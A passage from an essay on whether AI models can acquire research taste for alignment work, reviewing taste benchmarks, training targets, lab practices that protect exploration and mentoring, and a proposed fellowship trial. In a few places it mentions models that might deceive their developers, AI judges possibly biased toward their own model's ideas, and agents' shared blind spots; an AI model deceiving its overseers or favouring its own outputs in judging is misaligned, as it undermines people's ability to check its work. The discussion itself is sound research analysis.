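The researchers' first judgments agreed only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when researchers reported strong confidence after a discussion, colleagues who had not taken part in it agreed with them 68% of the time. For strongly confident judgments made before discussion, agreement was only 59%. Averaging the two partners' scores gave no improvement either, so the conversations themselves seem to have helped. These confident judgments made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

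Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the chosen answers 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human accuracy.

Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 23% of disagreements, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. An AI assistant without any research taste could probably prevent many disagreements of the last two kinds by checking whether researchers had understood the proposal and by searching the literature.

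The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' answer 60% of the time. The others all scored within the range expected from guessing. A score of 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky: it improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

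Part of the models' difficulty may be easy to fix. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models often did anyway. On 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. There seem to be no published scores for later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark results cover models current in August 2026.

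In the online discussion of *TASTE*, readers also questioned whether the comparison with people was fair. One pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that reasoning models should be able to use extra thinking time at least as well, but conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. A supervisor deciding how a junior colleague will spend four months would normally take longer.

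Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind trial in December 2025. They entered two AI-written proposals in the real selection for Anthropic's fellowship, against proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. One finished last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. People had chosen these two from 40, so the results partly reflect human taste.

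### The next step in a research session

Anthropic's own test gives a more favorable impression. Anthropic examined sessions from early 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

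Anthropic chose these moments because the human had gone wrong, which gives any other adviser an advantage. Suppose a researcher and a model each independently pick a good next step 70% of the time. In the moments when the researcher picked a bad one, the model will pick a better one 70% of the time, even though its judgment is no better overall. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison and presents the test mainly as a way to track models over time.

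It also tested 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong, and models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% win rates held for all weak and strong moves, the model's suggestion would be better more than half the time only if at least 68% of researchers' moves were weak. The judge, a copy of Claude, preferred the human's move too often in this second set to have always favored Claude's ideas, but it could still have a smaller bias toward them.

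Mythos Preview's 64% is compatible with the near-chance scores on TASTE because the two tests measure different kinds of taste. Choosing the next step in debugging takes tactical taste. The model can read hours of relevant work, and the judge knows what eventually solved the problem. Choosing between two proposals is closer to strategic taste. The model sees only two short texts, and its choice is scored against another person's opinion of work that nobody has done. A model could therefore give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck and still be a poor guide to which project to start.

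### Designing experiments and choosing problems

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which has a larger human comparison group, supports the same conclusion. It measured how efficiently a model designs experiments when someone else has chosen the problem. The tasks were eight unpublished problems in AI development, including one kind of safety work (making models resist adversarial prompts). The model described each experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it, and the model used the results to design the next one. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI advice, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

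The score, called a compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the time the model needed. If an expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20 to reach the same result, the multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only about every 15 months.

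This is the best evidence for the replacement argument so far, but it covers only tactical taste on tasks with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant. The lower multiplier also understates how the model compares with people, because the experts in the baseline could see their scores. Most alignment questions are more like the tasks with the scoring method withheld than the original ones.

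The models were also worse than the experts at deciding which results to trust. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of 540 final submissions from the models contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either, though a 40-hour scored contest may not require one.

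*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models more freedom by asking them to propose their own small follow-up experiments to seven recent papers on language processing. Separate agents then attempted every experiment, including the ones the proposing model ranked last. AI reviewers judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. However, 66% of the experiments that agents completed built on the original paper, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, four leading models, each working once alone and once as a team, all listed the same check first.

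The models had more trouble choosing among their own ideas. The experiment a model ranked highest was also the reviewers' favorite more often than chance would predict, but Kanke found no evidence that this ranking beat simply taking the experiment the model had written down first. The reviewers were also AI models, so the result depends on their taste too.

Political science provides the clearest contrast between designing a study and choosing its question. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. AI graders and doctoral candidates, who didn't know the source of the proposals, compared them with summaries of well-known papers by the political economist James Snyder. Almost all the leading models released in 2026 beat Snyder's published work on research design, but their questions mostly did not beat his. Claude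 Fable 5.1 was the only model to do significantly better than Snyder on the choice of question, and no OpenAI model won more than half its comparisons, according to a report by 杨亮 (2026) for the Chinese outlet DoNews.

But the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether a model could learn what makes a question good, or whether people value a question partly because a person chose it. TASTE's 53% raises the same difficulty for alignment. If experienced researchers cannot agree, a model that disagrees with them may have bad taste, good taste or just different priorities. But the value of a question in alignment is not only a matter of opinion, because if a future model deceives its developers, it will matter whether anyone had worked on detecting deception.

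### What each target rewards

Developers who want to train a model's taste need many examples with answers, and each source of answers rewards something slightly different.

Citations are the most plentiful source. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above that of GPT-5.4, a much more general model. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which were published after the period its training data covered.

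They then used this judge to train a second model to propose several follow-up ideas for a paper. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With eight ideas, one that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. The trained model's ideas were judged to have more potential than those of untrained models, but citations couldn't confirm this because the ideas were unpublished.

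Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that citations reflect author visibility, journal prestige and network effects more than quality. Citations may also favor crowded topics. If 200 people work on monitoring models and five work on an unfashionable alternative, a mediocre paper on monitoring can collect more citations than an excellent paper on the alternative. Matching papers by field doesn't remove this advantage, since both papers belong to computer science. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI receive more citations while covering a narrower range of topics, so a model trained on citations could learn to favor work that narrows a field.

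A benchmark can also reward models for proposing what researchers go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models' ideas matched those in the human papers only 18% as much as the papers' ideas matched each other. The models often identified the same problems as the papers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

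On this measure, even an excellent proposal counts as a failure if nobody else thought of it. Zhong and colleagues therefore had experts review the proposals without knowing who wrote them. Proposals that matched no human paper got the worst reviews, which suggests that most were weak rather than overlooked opportunities. However, the experts were only predicting whether the proposals would succeed, and reviewers can underrate an unfamiliar approach for the same reasons that a field neglects it.

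Trehan and Chopra compared models with individual authors instead. Eight models chose between the next step that a paper's authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. They consistently chose the authors' step in 45% to 67.5% of 80 pairs. Always picking the option whose wording was more similar to the paper would have scored 80%, so agreeing with authors isn't proof of judgment. In 24 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the other option, which often scaled up or generalized the existing result. The models came from five companies, so a laboratory that consults several of them may still get the same recommendation.

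Experimental results are the only target that doesn't depend on people's preferences. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. Without special preparation, leading models of the time did no better than guessing. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,600 experimental records and found that models predict the results of new experiments better when they have lessons from earlier ones. When models with such lessons chose which experiments to run, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger.

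This resembles how Nanda thinks people acquire taste, by making many decisions and seeing the outcomes. A model has a great advantage because a company can give it the records of every experiment its staff and agents have run. Such a model could surpass the people who produced the records, which would be harder for a model trained to copy their opinions.

The advantage is smaller for strategic taste. If 100 researchers each choose two problems a year, a model can learn from all 200 choices, while each person learns from two. But the model has to wait as long as the researchers do for the outcomes, and for many safety projects nobody records an outcome that a machine could use. A model trained on measurable outcomes may also come to favor problems with measurable results, and strengthen the existing bias toward them.

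### When people supply the answers

For questions without measurable results, Baig and colleagues expect that developers will have to keep collecting human judgments. Tests scored against those judgments can give only limited support to the replacement argument. Suppose every pair of proposals has a right answer, and two researchers judge independently and equally well. If they agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. A model with perfect taste would then score about 87% against one researcher's answers, and a model that had also learned that researcher's mistakes would score higher.

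The answers also become less useful if the people who give them have learned their taste from models. Suppose later researchers accept the model's preference on half of the pairs and judge the rest as researchers do now. A model that scores 60% today would then score 80% without having improved. To notice this, a laboratory would need some people whose judgment had developed independently of models, and it would lose them by relying on the replacement argument too early.

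Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves the errors people are least likely to notice, and that agents built from the same model will tend to share them. If these agents set research directions, the overlap in their errors could matter more than the number of errors. Suppose ten teams each decide whether a certain danger deserves study. If each team independently has a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing it, the chance that all ten do so is about six in a million. If all ten instead follow one model that has a 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance is 10%. Human teams also copy each other, so their real risk is much higher than six in a million. Even so, a model could have better taste than any single researcher and still make the field as a whole more likely to overlook a danger.

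The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He separates empirical alignment research from conceptual work, such as reasoning about what future systems might do. People can evaluate empirical work much as they do in other sciences, by repeating experiments or testing predictions. If AI can safely do much of this empirical work, the results could help people evaluate conceptual work too, for instance by providing better ways to detect dishonesty in the models that do it.

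Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that some tasks are easier to check than others, but they disagree about how far success on the easier tasks will help with the harder ones. Anthropic relied on this distinction in August, when it had agents correct ten alignment failures and used an objective benchmark to check whether each fix worked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports the experiment, warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

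In the tests of taste, models do best where experiments can correct them, which fits Carlsmith's view. The tests provide less support for the next step in the argument. TASTE calls it uncertain whether judgment that models acquire on easily checked research will transfer to research that is hard to check, and some of the evidence is discouraging. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of agents' abilities when TASTE came out, yet both scored near chance on it.

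### Whether people should leave technical safety research

A practical version of the replacement argument is that people should leave technical safety research to AI and do something else. Someone who starts at the end of 2026 and needs four years to develop good taste will be ready at the end of 2030. By then, models may be better at every part of the job. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, but people choosing a career have to take the possibility seriously. They could instead work on regulation, security, or persuading companies to act on safety findings, where a shortage of people may do more harm.

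This argument is reasonable for some individuals, especially those whose main skill is running well-specified experiments, but it is much weaker as advice to everyone. The measured trend concerns designing experiments for a given problem, and no comparable measurement exists for choosing safety problems. Wrongly stopping training would also do more harm than wrongly continuing it. If people stop and models' strategic judgment stalls or turns out to have a shared flaw, the field will need years to rebuild what it lost, whereas continuing to train people whom models later overtake would waste some years of work by a few hundred people.

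The number of people needed could still fall a lot. TASTE took its answers from ten researchers, and a field might manage with a fairly small group that sets directions and checks what agents produce. But a small group would have fewer people likely to disagree with a popular idea, and losing any one of them would matter more. Anthropic expects that if AI develops itself, people will move most of their effort to oversight, validation and verification. They will have to decide which of a model's results to trust, so they will need at least that part of research taste even if they no longer choose experiments.

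## Laboratory practices that could preserve exploration and training

Organizations had trouble protecting exploration long before AI, so laboratories can start with some older remedies. Levinthal and March group these by whether they change incentives, organizational structure, people's beliefs, or the choice of whom to promote, and each has drawbacks.

### Remedies from organizational theory

Societies encourage risky searches by rewarding success, for example with patents, and by softening failure, for example with bankruptcy laws. Levinthal and March think organizations are usually better at softening failure. A laboratory can't easily offer a very large reward for a breakthrough in detecting deception, but it can promise that a well-run project on an untested idea won't count against anyone at the next review if it fails. The promise also protects people who chose badly, so someone still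 has to judge whether the project was well run.

An organization can encourage exploration by changing its structure in ways that make it worse at exploitation. People who forget old lessons, or never hear about a colleague's solution, try things that a more efficient organization would not. Most of these experiments are foolish, but one or two may lead to something new. A company can also put a new venture in a separate unit, but it may end up with several units that each refine their own methods without coordinating. A third option is to have newcomers adopt the organization's beliefs more slowly, as in March's simulation, although newcomers get ahead by adopting them quickly.

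Beliefs matter because people take more risks when they fall short of a target, at least until their survival is in doubt. Most people fall short if they compare themselves with the best performers. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (Defant, Hodges and Kravitz, 2026) describes a summer program for undergraduate mathematicians in Duluth, Minnesota, where something like this may have happened. Several of the ten students felt that easier results were no longer worth pursuing now that AI could produce substantial proofs. The organizers thought this had gone too far, since beginners learn from modest problems.

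People also explore more when they underestimate the risk. Most overconfident people fail, but the organization gains from the few who succeed. Overconfidence is a poor way to encourage exploration in alignment research, because the confidence to try an odd idea can also lead someone to trust a bad safety method. Promotion has a similar effect, because managers made overconfident by past luck may back bold projects for the wrong reasons.

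### Keeping the search wide

**Distinct directions.** Giving people and agents different starting points stops them all from beginning with the most obvious idea. A team of Anthropic's agents did better this way in April 2026, but in a larger experiment in August the added variety soon disappeared. Running more copies of an agent is no substitute for different starting points. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents working in parallel from identical prompts still concentrated on similar proposals. Telling agents to be different may not be enough either. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a setup in which three agents were told to keep their ideas diverse and one was told to open new branches. The collapse its title reports is a reason to check what agents actually propose.

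*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes a way to get a single agent unstuck. The method copies the agent's files into several branches and clears the conversation, so each branch has the earlier work but not the earlier reasoning. After a fixed period, the agent continues from the branch with the highest score and abandons the others. On thirteen long research and engineering tasks, the method beat uninterrupted runs that used the same amount of computing. But it needs a score to choose a branch. For a question without one, a person would have to read every branch.

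The main drawback of assigning directions is the work wasted on bad ones. The practice can fail if one person or one model writes all the directions, or if agents drift back to the same method. A laboratory could have several researchers write directions independently, measure the entropy of the agents' ideas every day, and reassign some agents when it falls. It should do this only for open questions. Chen and colleagues warn that low diversity is appropriate for some tasks, and that forcing diversity on those tasks may lead models to make things up.

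**Partly separate teams.** Simulations suggest that groups retain more good ideas when they have only a few links to each other. For AI agents, however, *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by developers who used agents to help build an AI system, recommends more communication to make their research directions less similar. Wen and colleagues also got the best results when each agent had a full local copy of the others' findings.

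The effect of sharing on exploration may depend on what the teams share. An agent can choose a different direction if it knows which ones others have taken, but it may join them if it sees which direction is getting the best results. A laboratory could share code, data, bugs and a list of current projects immediately, but have each team write its interpretation of its own results before reading other teams' interpretations. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on research teams.

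Separation also affects how an organization handles errors. Levinthal and March argue that closely connected units notice each other's problems quickly but struggle to find the causes, because so much is changing at once. Separate units diagnose their own problems more easily, but other units may never hear about them. That would be a problem if one team found a flaw in a widely used deception test, because every other team would need to know that day. Separation could also make work more isolating. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, reports that Anthropic's engineering leader Fiona Fung has said some employees already felt lonely using Claude Code.

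**Reserved time and computing.** A manager who compares projects every month will tend to favor those with a score. Setting aside time and computing for exploration in advance avoids this comparison. Wen and colleagues hope that automation will free researchers from well-specified problems to work on vaguer and riskier ones, but the freed hours could just as easily go to supervising more well-specified work. People still have plenty to decide. In the *Atria Dawn* project, agents proposed the option in 55.4% of decisions about methods and parameters, but only 16.9% of decisions about goals or scope.

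The evidence that a reserve improves research is weak, consisting mostly of theory and individual cases, such as the MATS mentors who gave Boyd Kane's team five weeks to explore. The computing would cost little, since a tenth of the 800 agent-hours in Anthropic's April experiment would have cost about $1,760. Researchers' time is scarcer. If those 80 hours produced 40 short reports and each took an hour to assess, a researcher would need a full working week to assess them all.

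A reserve for exploration fails if people use it for other work before every deadline, or if managers judge the results by the usual measures. MATS gave each fellow in its summer 2026 program a $12,000 computing budget, but a budget alone doesn't encourage work on questions where progress can't be scored. For research funding as a whole, Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose that funders manage their portfolios to keep a wide range of questions open.

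**Hiring from outside the field.** Newcomers who learned elsewhere can correct an organization's beliefs. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional pipelines overlook. It also considers research diversity when it chooses mentors, according to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of its organizers. The organizer's impression is that recent cohorts contain a smaller share of "Connectors," who create new research agendas, but more of them in total. This doesn't show whether the fellows' ideas became more varied.

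Outsiders need mentoring, and Nanda warns that research taste often transfers poorly between fields. The practice also fails if the selection process favors one type of person. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, so its assessment criteria now have a large effect on who gets in. In the discussion of the essay, a critic argued that recent fellows are better at machine learning but understand less about why AI might be dangerous. The organizer disputed the second point but agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about the ability to carry out research.

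**Different models.** Models from several companies help if they have different blind spots. They often don't: the errors of four leading models in chemistry and physics had correlations above 0.8. When *n* equally good models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models. With four models and a correlation of 0.8, this is about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be 2.1. Using a second model costs little beyond the setup, although it may be weaker than the first. The danger is that researchers treat agreement as confirmation. Disagreement is more informative, because it tells them where a person should look.

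### Training practices already in use

Anthropic said in its 2025 staff study that it was discussing with staff how to bring teams together, support professional development and set good practices for working with AI. It was also supporting CodePath, an outside organization that was adapting computer science courses, and considering ways to retrain people or change their roles. It expected to share more concrete plans in 2026. These were mostly intentions, with no results to assess.

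Some of Anthropic's engineers had already started practicing without AI. One occasionally solved a problem by hand to stay sharp, even when Claude could have done it. That suits someone who already has the skill, but a senior colleague thought people earlier in their careers would need "a lot of deliberate effort" to keep growing instead of accepting whatever the model produced.

**Longer fellowships** give novices time to see how a choice of project turns out. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page describes a main program of 10 to 12 weeks, in which fellows develop research directions with their mentors and gradually become more independent. MATS says over 80% of fellows then receive a funded extension of 6 to 12 months with continued mentoring.

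If a project takes 3.6 months with agents, a fellow can't finish one in a 12-week fellowship. A 12-month extension would give them time for four projects in total. At $7,680 a month, the stipend for the extension would be about $92,000, not including computing and mentors' time. Extensions go to fellows who show strong potential, so we can't tell from their later success how much the extra months contributed. Fellows would also develop little strategic taste during an extension if someone else chose all four projects.

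**Structured evaluations.** MATS gives applicants to its empirical track one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill, and mentors also rate the fellows. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that measures of technical ability, including these ratings, have risen consistently, but the same critic suspected that newer mentors value different skills. Comparing each mentor's ratings over time would help settle this. Ratings of taste need particular care because the researchers behind the TASTE benchmark agreed so little with each other. Two mentors could score each fellow separately and then discuss why they differ, though this would take twice as much mentor time.

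**The Duluth program.** Each student in Duluth spent nine weeks on an open mathematical problem. The organizers considered banning AI but decided against it because students will need AI as professionals, and because a ban would have been almost impossible to enforce fairly and would have damaged trust. Instead, Defant and colleagues told students to think hard about a problem for about a day before asking AI to help solve it. They encouraged students to use AI freely for literature searches, code and examples, and asked them to keep track of how they used it.

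The organizers' most useful observation about taste concerns "temperature checks," in which students asked a model whether an idea was promising. Some pursued weak conjectures a model had suggested. Others gave up too soon because a model had called a problem difficult, and a few succeeded despite a model's pessimistic answer.

Some projects, such as exploring the properties of a newly defined object, had no fixed conjecture to prove and gave students practice in choosing questions. One student found so many good directions that the organizers had to stop the search to get the writing started. But these projects took more preparation and worked less well for students who preferred concrete goals.

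It is hard to keep students thinking when they use AI tools. One AI editing tool listed problems in a draft but made no changes, leaving students to decide what to do about each one. Human editors then received better drafts, but some students accepted every suggestion and reran the tool until it found no more errors.

This evidence comes from ten students with no comparison group, and only a minority used AI often. One organizer also joined the AI company Axiom Math, which donated to the program, while working on the article. Neither fact gives an obvious reason to doubt the specific failures the article reports.

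Before the summer, the organizers tested 20 problems on ChatGPT and discarded the eight it solved. They regretted this, and now think some of the eight could have been starting points for students. Solved problems might also be good training for taste, since a mentor who knows the solution can tell a student within days whether an approach was promising.

### Proposed training practices

**Predicting before asking.** Nanda advises novices to predict a mentor's answer before hearing it. A full version of the exercise, with a later check against results, could work like this:

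1. Write down the decision, the options and your own choice.
2. Predict what the mentor will advise and why.
3. Ask, then repeat the mentor's reasoning in your own words until the mentor agrees with your version.
4. Note which consideration you missed.
5. Estimate the probability that the chosen experiment will work, and check it when the result arrives.

The last step is to calculate the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the estimated probability and *o* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. A fellow who says 80% scores 0.04 if the experiment works and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who makes 150 yes-or-no predictions in a year can measure their accuracy to within about 8 percentage points. Two project choices a year are far too few for a useful estimate, so the score mainly measures tactical taste.

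Heidari and Mohseni similarly recommend that researchers interpret their results before asking a model for other readings. They cite research on mammograms as evidence that people anchor on an AI's suggestion. But in two of the trials from the Stanford review, making students work alone before using AI did not improve their later test scores. Making a prediction first delays help by minutes, so it shouldn't do much harm, but its benefits are unproven.

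The exercise could teach fellows to copy a mentor's mistakes, and their tastes could become more alike if they all practice on the same AI model. Changing mentors and checking predictions against results would reduce these risks.

**Working unaided until competent.** Heidari and Mohseni propose two conditions for giving a research task to AI. The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results, and must keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must keep deciding which questions matter and what the findings mean. Early-career researchers would therefore choose methods, run them and diagnose errors without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent, and could then delegate more.

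The best evidence for this comes from the experiments on programmers, which tested knowledge rather than taste. The extra time required depends on how much practice people need. If a fellow diagnoses ten failed runs by hand, taking three hours over each instead of 15 minutes with an agent, that adds 27.5 hours. A laboratory could spare that time for one skill but not for every skill in the field, so it would have to concentrate on the skills people need to check an agent's work.

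Fellows could also use AI secretly. Heidari and Mohseni accept that nobody can police this outside supervised settings, and suggest testing the skills directly, however students acquired them. Students would defend their methods aloud, perform an analysis live, and critique work they have not seen before.

**Labs could log fellows' decisions and score them later.** The Duluth students recorded their AI use, and the *Atria Dawn* developers recorded who proposed each option. A training log would include both, along with the fellow's reasons, a prediction and a date for reviewing the outcome. The lab could then check whether a fellow's own choices turn out better or worse than the ones they accept from a model.

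Agents could make such a log much more informative by running the experiment the fellow rejected, because a researcher normally sees only the outcome of the chosen option. Wen and colleagues suggest that researchers use agents to find out how well a direction would work with a given amount of computing. A 20-hour test would cost about $440 at their rate. This works for small experiments with measurable results, but not for a rejected three-year research program.

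Good decisions sometimes have bad outcomes, so reviewers should read the reasons for a decision before they see its result. If managers use the logs to decide on promotions, people will record safe choices and cautious predictions, so laboratories should use the logs only to train researchers.

**Rewarding and supporting mentors.** Heidari and Mohseni want universities to consider mentoring in promotions, and to measure it by what trainees later do independently. The number of papers written with trainees would be easy to inflate with AI. Heidari and Mohseni also want funders to accept mentoring time as a legitimate research cost.

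Some of this work could be done without a leading researcher. *The Research Guide* (Samsonau and Pearce, 2026) proposes a new profession for teaching research before and outside doctoral programs. Its members would use cognitive apprenticeship, in which an expert explains their reasoning, supports the learner's attempts, and gradually withdraws the support. Fellowships could borrow the idea. MATS already gives each fellow a research manager, who could run the prediction exercise and review the log while the mentor answers the hardest questions. This would ease the shortage of mentors if managers can do it well, which is untested.

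### The case against slower work

All of these practices take time, and alignment researchers may not have much. Suppose a fellow spends 20% of one year on unaided practice, and as a result does work worth 10% more in every later year. The gains make up for the lost work after two more years. If decisive AI systems arrive before then, the fellow should have spent the time on research.

A laboratory that postpones automated work on alignment failures so that novices can practice may also release models with faults that agents could have reduced. Agents quickly found ways to improve models' behavior on ten measured alignment failures. In Anthropic's test on deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

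The field is also growing more slowly than the companies whose systems it studies. *AI safety undervalues founders* estimates that the number of trained researchers deployed in AI safety grows by 25% a year, while leading AI companies double or triple in size. At those rates, the field would roughly double in three years and the companies would grow at least eightfold. Longer training would widen the gap at first. The essay's critic doubted that adding researchers quickly would help, and thought that much of the recent growth had simply supplied staff to AI companies.

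Competition further discourages laboratories from investing in training and exploration. A laboratory pays the full cost of training people carefully, but they may leave for a rival, and the results of exploration can also spread to rivals. Fellowships and funders are better placed to pay for both, because they benefit when a former fellow does good work anywhere in the field.

Heidari and Mohseni concede that urgent needs can justify giving up some understanding for speed. Their framework allows this trade-off under four conditions: the stakes are exceptional, the affected people or their representatives decide democratically, researchers disclose the trade-off, and the results get priority for later study. A company that has to decide within weeks would struggle to arrange a democratic decision. In alignment research, giving up understanding could also mean relying on interpretation by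 an AI whose trustworthiness is in question.

Time pressure is a strong argument against months of unaided work, but a weak one against a one-minute prediction. Skilled people may also get more from their agents. In a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that Claude did more work per instruction for users with greater expertise in the subject. This is a correlation, and experts may bring different tasks, but it suggests that training can speed up work. A laboratory under time pressure could reasonably adopt predictions and logs now, and limit unaided practice to diagnosing failures and checking results.

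### A trial of two ways of using AI

A fellowship could test whether these practices work. Suppose 100 fellows join a 12-week program followed by a six-month extension. Within each mentor's group, the organizers randomly assign half to each way of using AI:

- The judgment-first group writes down a choice, a reason and a prediction before consulting a model about any important decision. Its members also diagnose their first ten failed runs themselves. Otherwise they use agents freely.
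- The open-use group uses agents however it likes, including to choose experiments and explain results.

Both groups get the same models, compute, mentoring and number of weeks. The organizers should let the number of projects differ, because the best argument for open use is that people learn from completing more projects.

After 12 weeks and again after the extension, everyone judges 60 pairs of unseen proposals without AI. Forty pairs describe small experiments that agents have already run, so the answers come from results rather than a mentor's opinion. At 20 agent-hours per experiment, preparing these pairs would cost about $35,000 for each test. The other 20 pairs test strategic taste, using old, unpublished grant applications whose outcomes funders now know. However, success may partly reflect who received the money, and fellows may recognize ideas that later became famous.

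Suppose fellows choose correctly about 60% of the time and their true ability varies with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With 50 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points across all 60 pairs. For the 20 grant pairs alone, the difference would have to be about 7 points to be detected as reliably. With a single cohort, the trial could therefore detect a large effect on strategic taste but probably not a small one.

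At the end, each fellow also writes three project ideas without AI. Researchers who don't know which group each fellow was in sort the ideas by topic and rate their quality, since variety is worth little if the ideas are bad. They then compare the entropy of the two groups' topic distributions. To see whether a difference could be due to chance, they can shuffle the group labels among the fellows thousands of times and count how often a gap at least as large appears.

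Fellows who share an office will exchange ideas and habits, which would make the comparison groups more alike and hide part of any effect. Assigning each mentor's fellows to the same comparison group would reduce this but require more fellows.

If the judgment-first group chose at least 5 points more accurately, that would support the claim that unrestricted AI use weakens the training of taste. If its ideas were also more varied and equally good, that would support the claim about exploration. The case would be stronger if the advantage lasted through the extension, and weaker if the group had produced much less useful research.

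Equal scores would favor open use, especially if that group completed more good work. With 100 fellows, a measured difference of zero would rule out a true loss of more than about 3.4 points at the usual 95% confidence level. The organizers should decide beforehand whether a loss of that size is acceptable, so that neither side can claim an uncertain result as support. If the open-use group did better on the unseen proposals, that would be good evidence that faster feedback teaches more than protected practice.

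Judgment-first fellows might also choose more accurately but propose a narrower range of projects, perhaps because they had learned to think like their mentors. In that case, the fellowship could keep the exercise but have fellows practice with several mentors who disagree.
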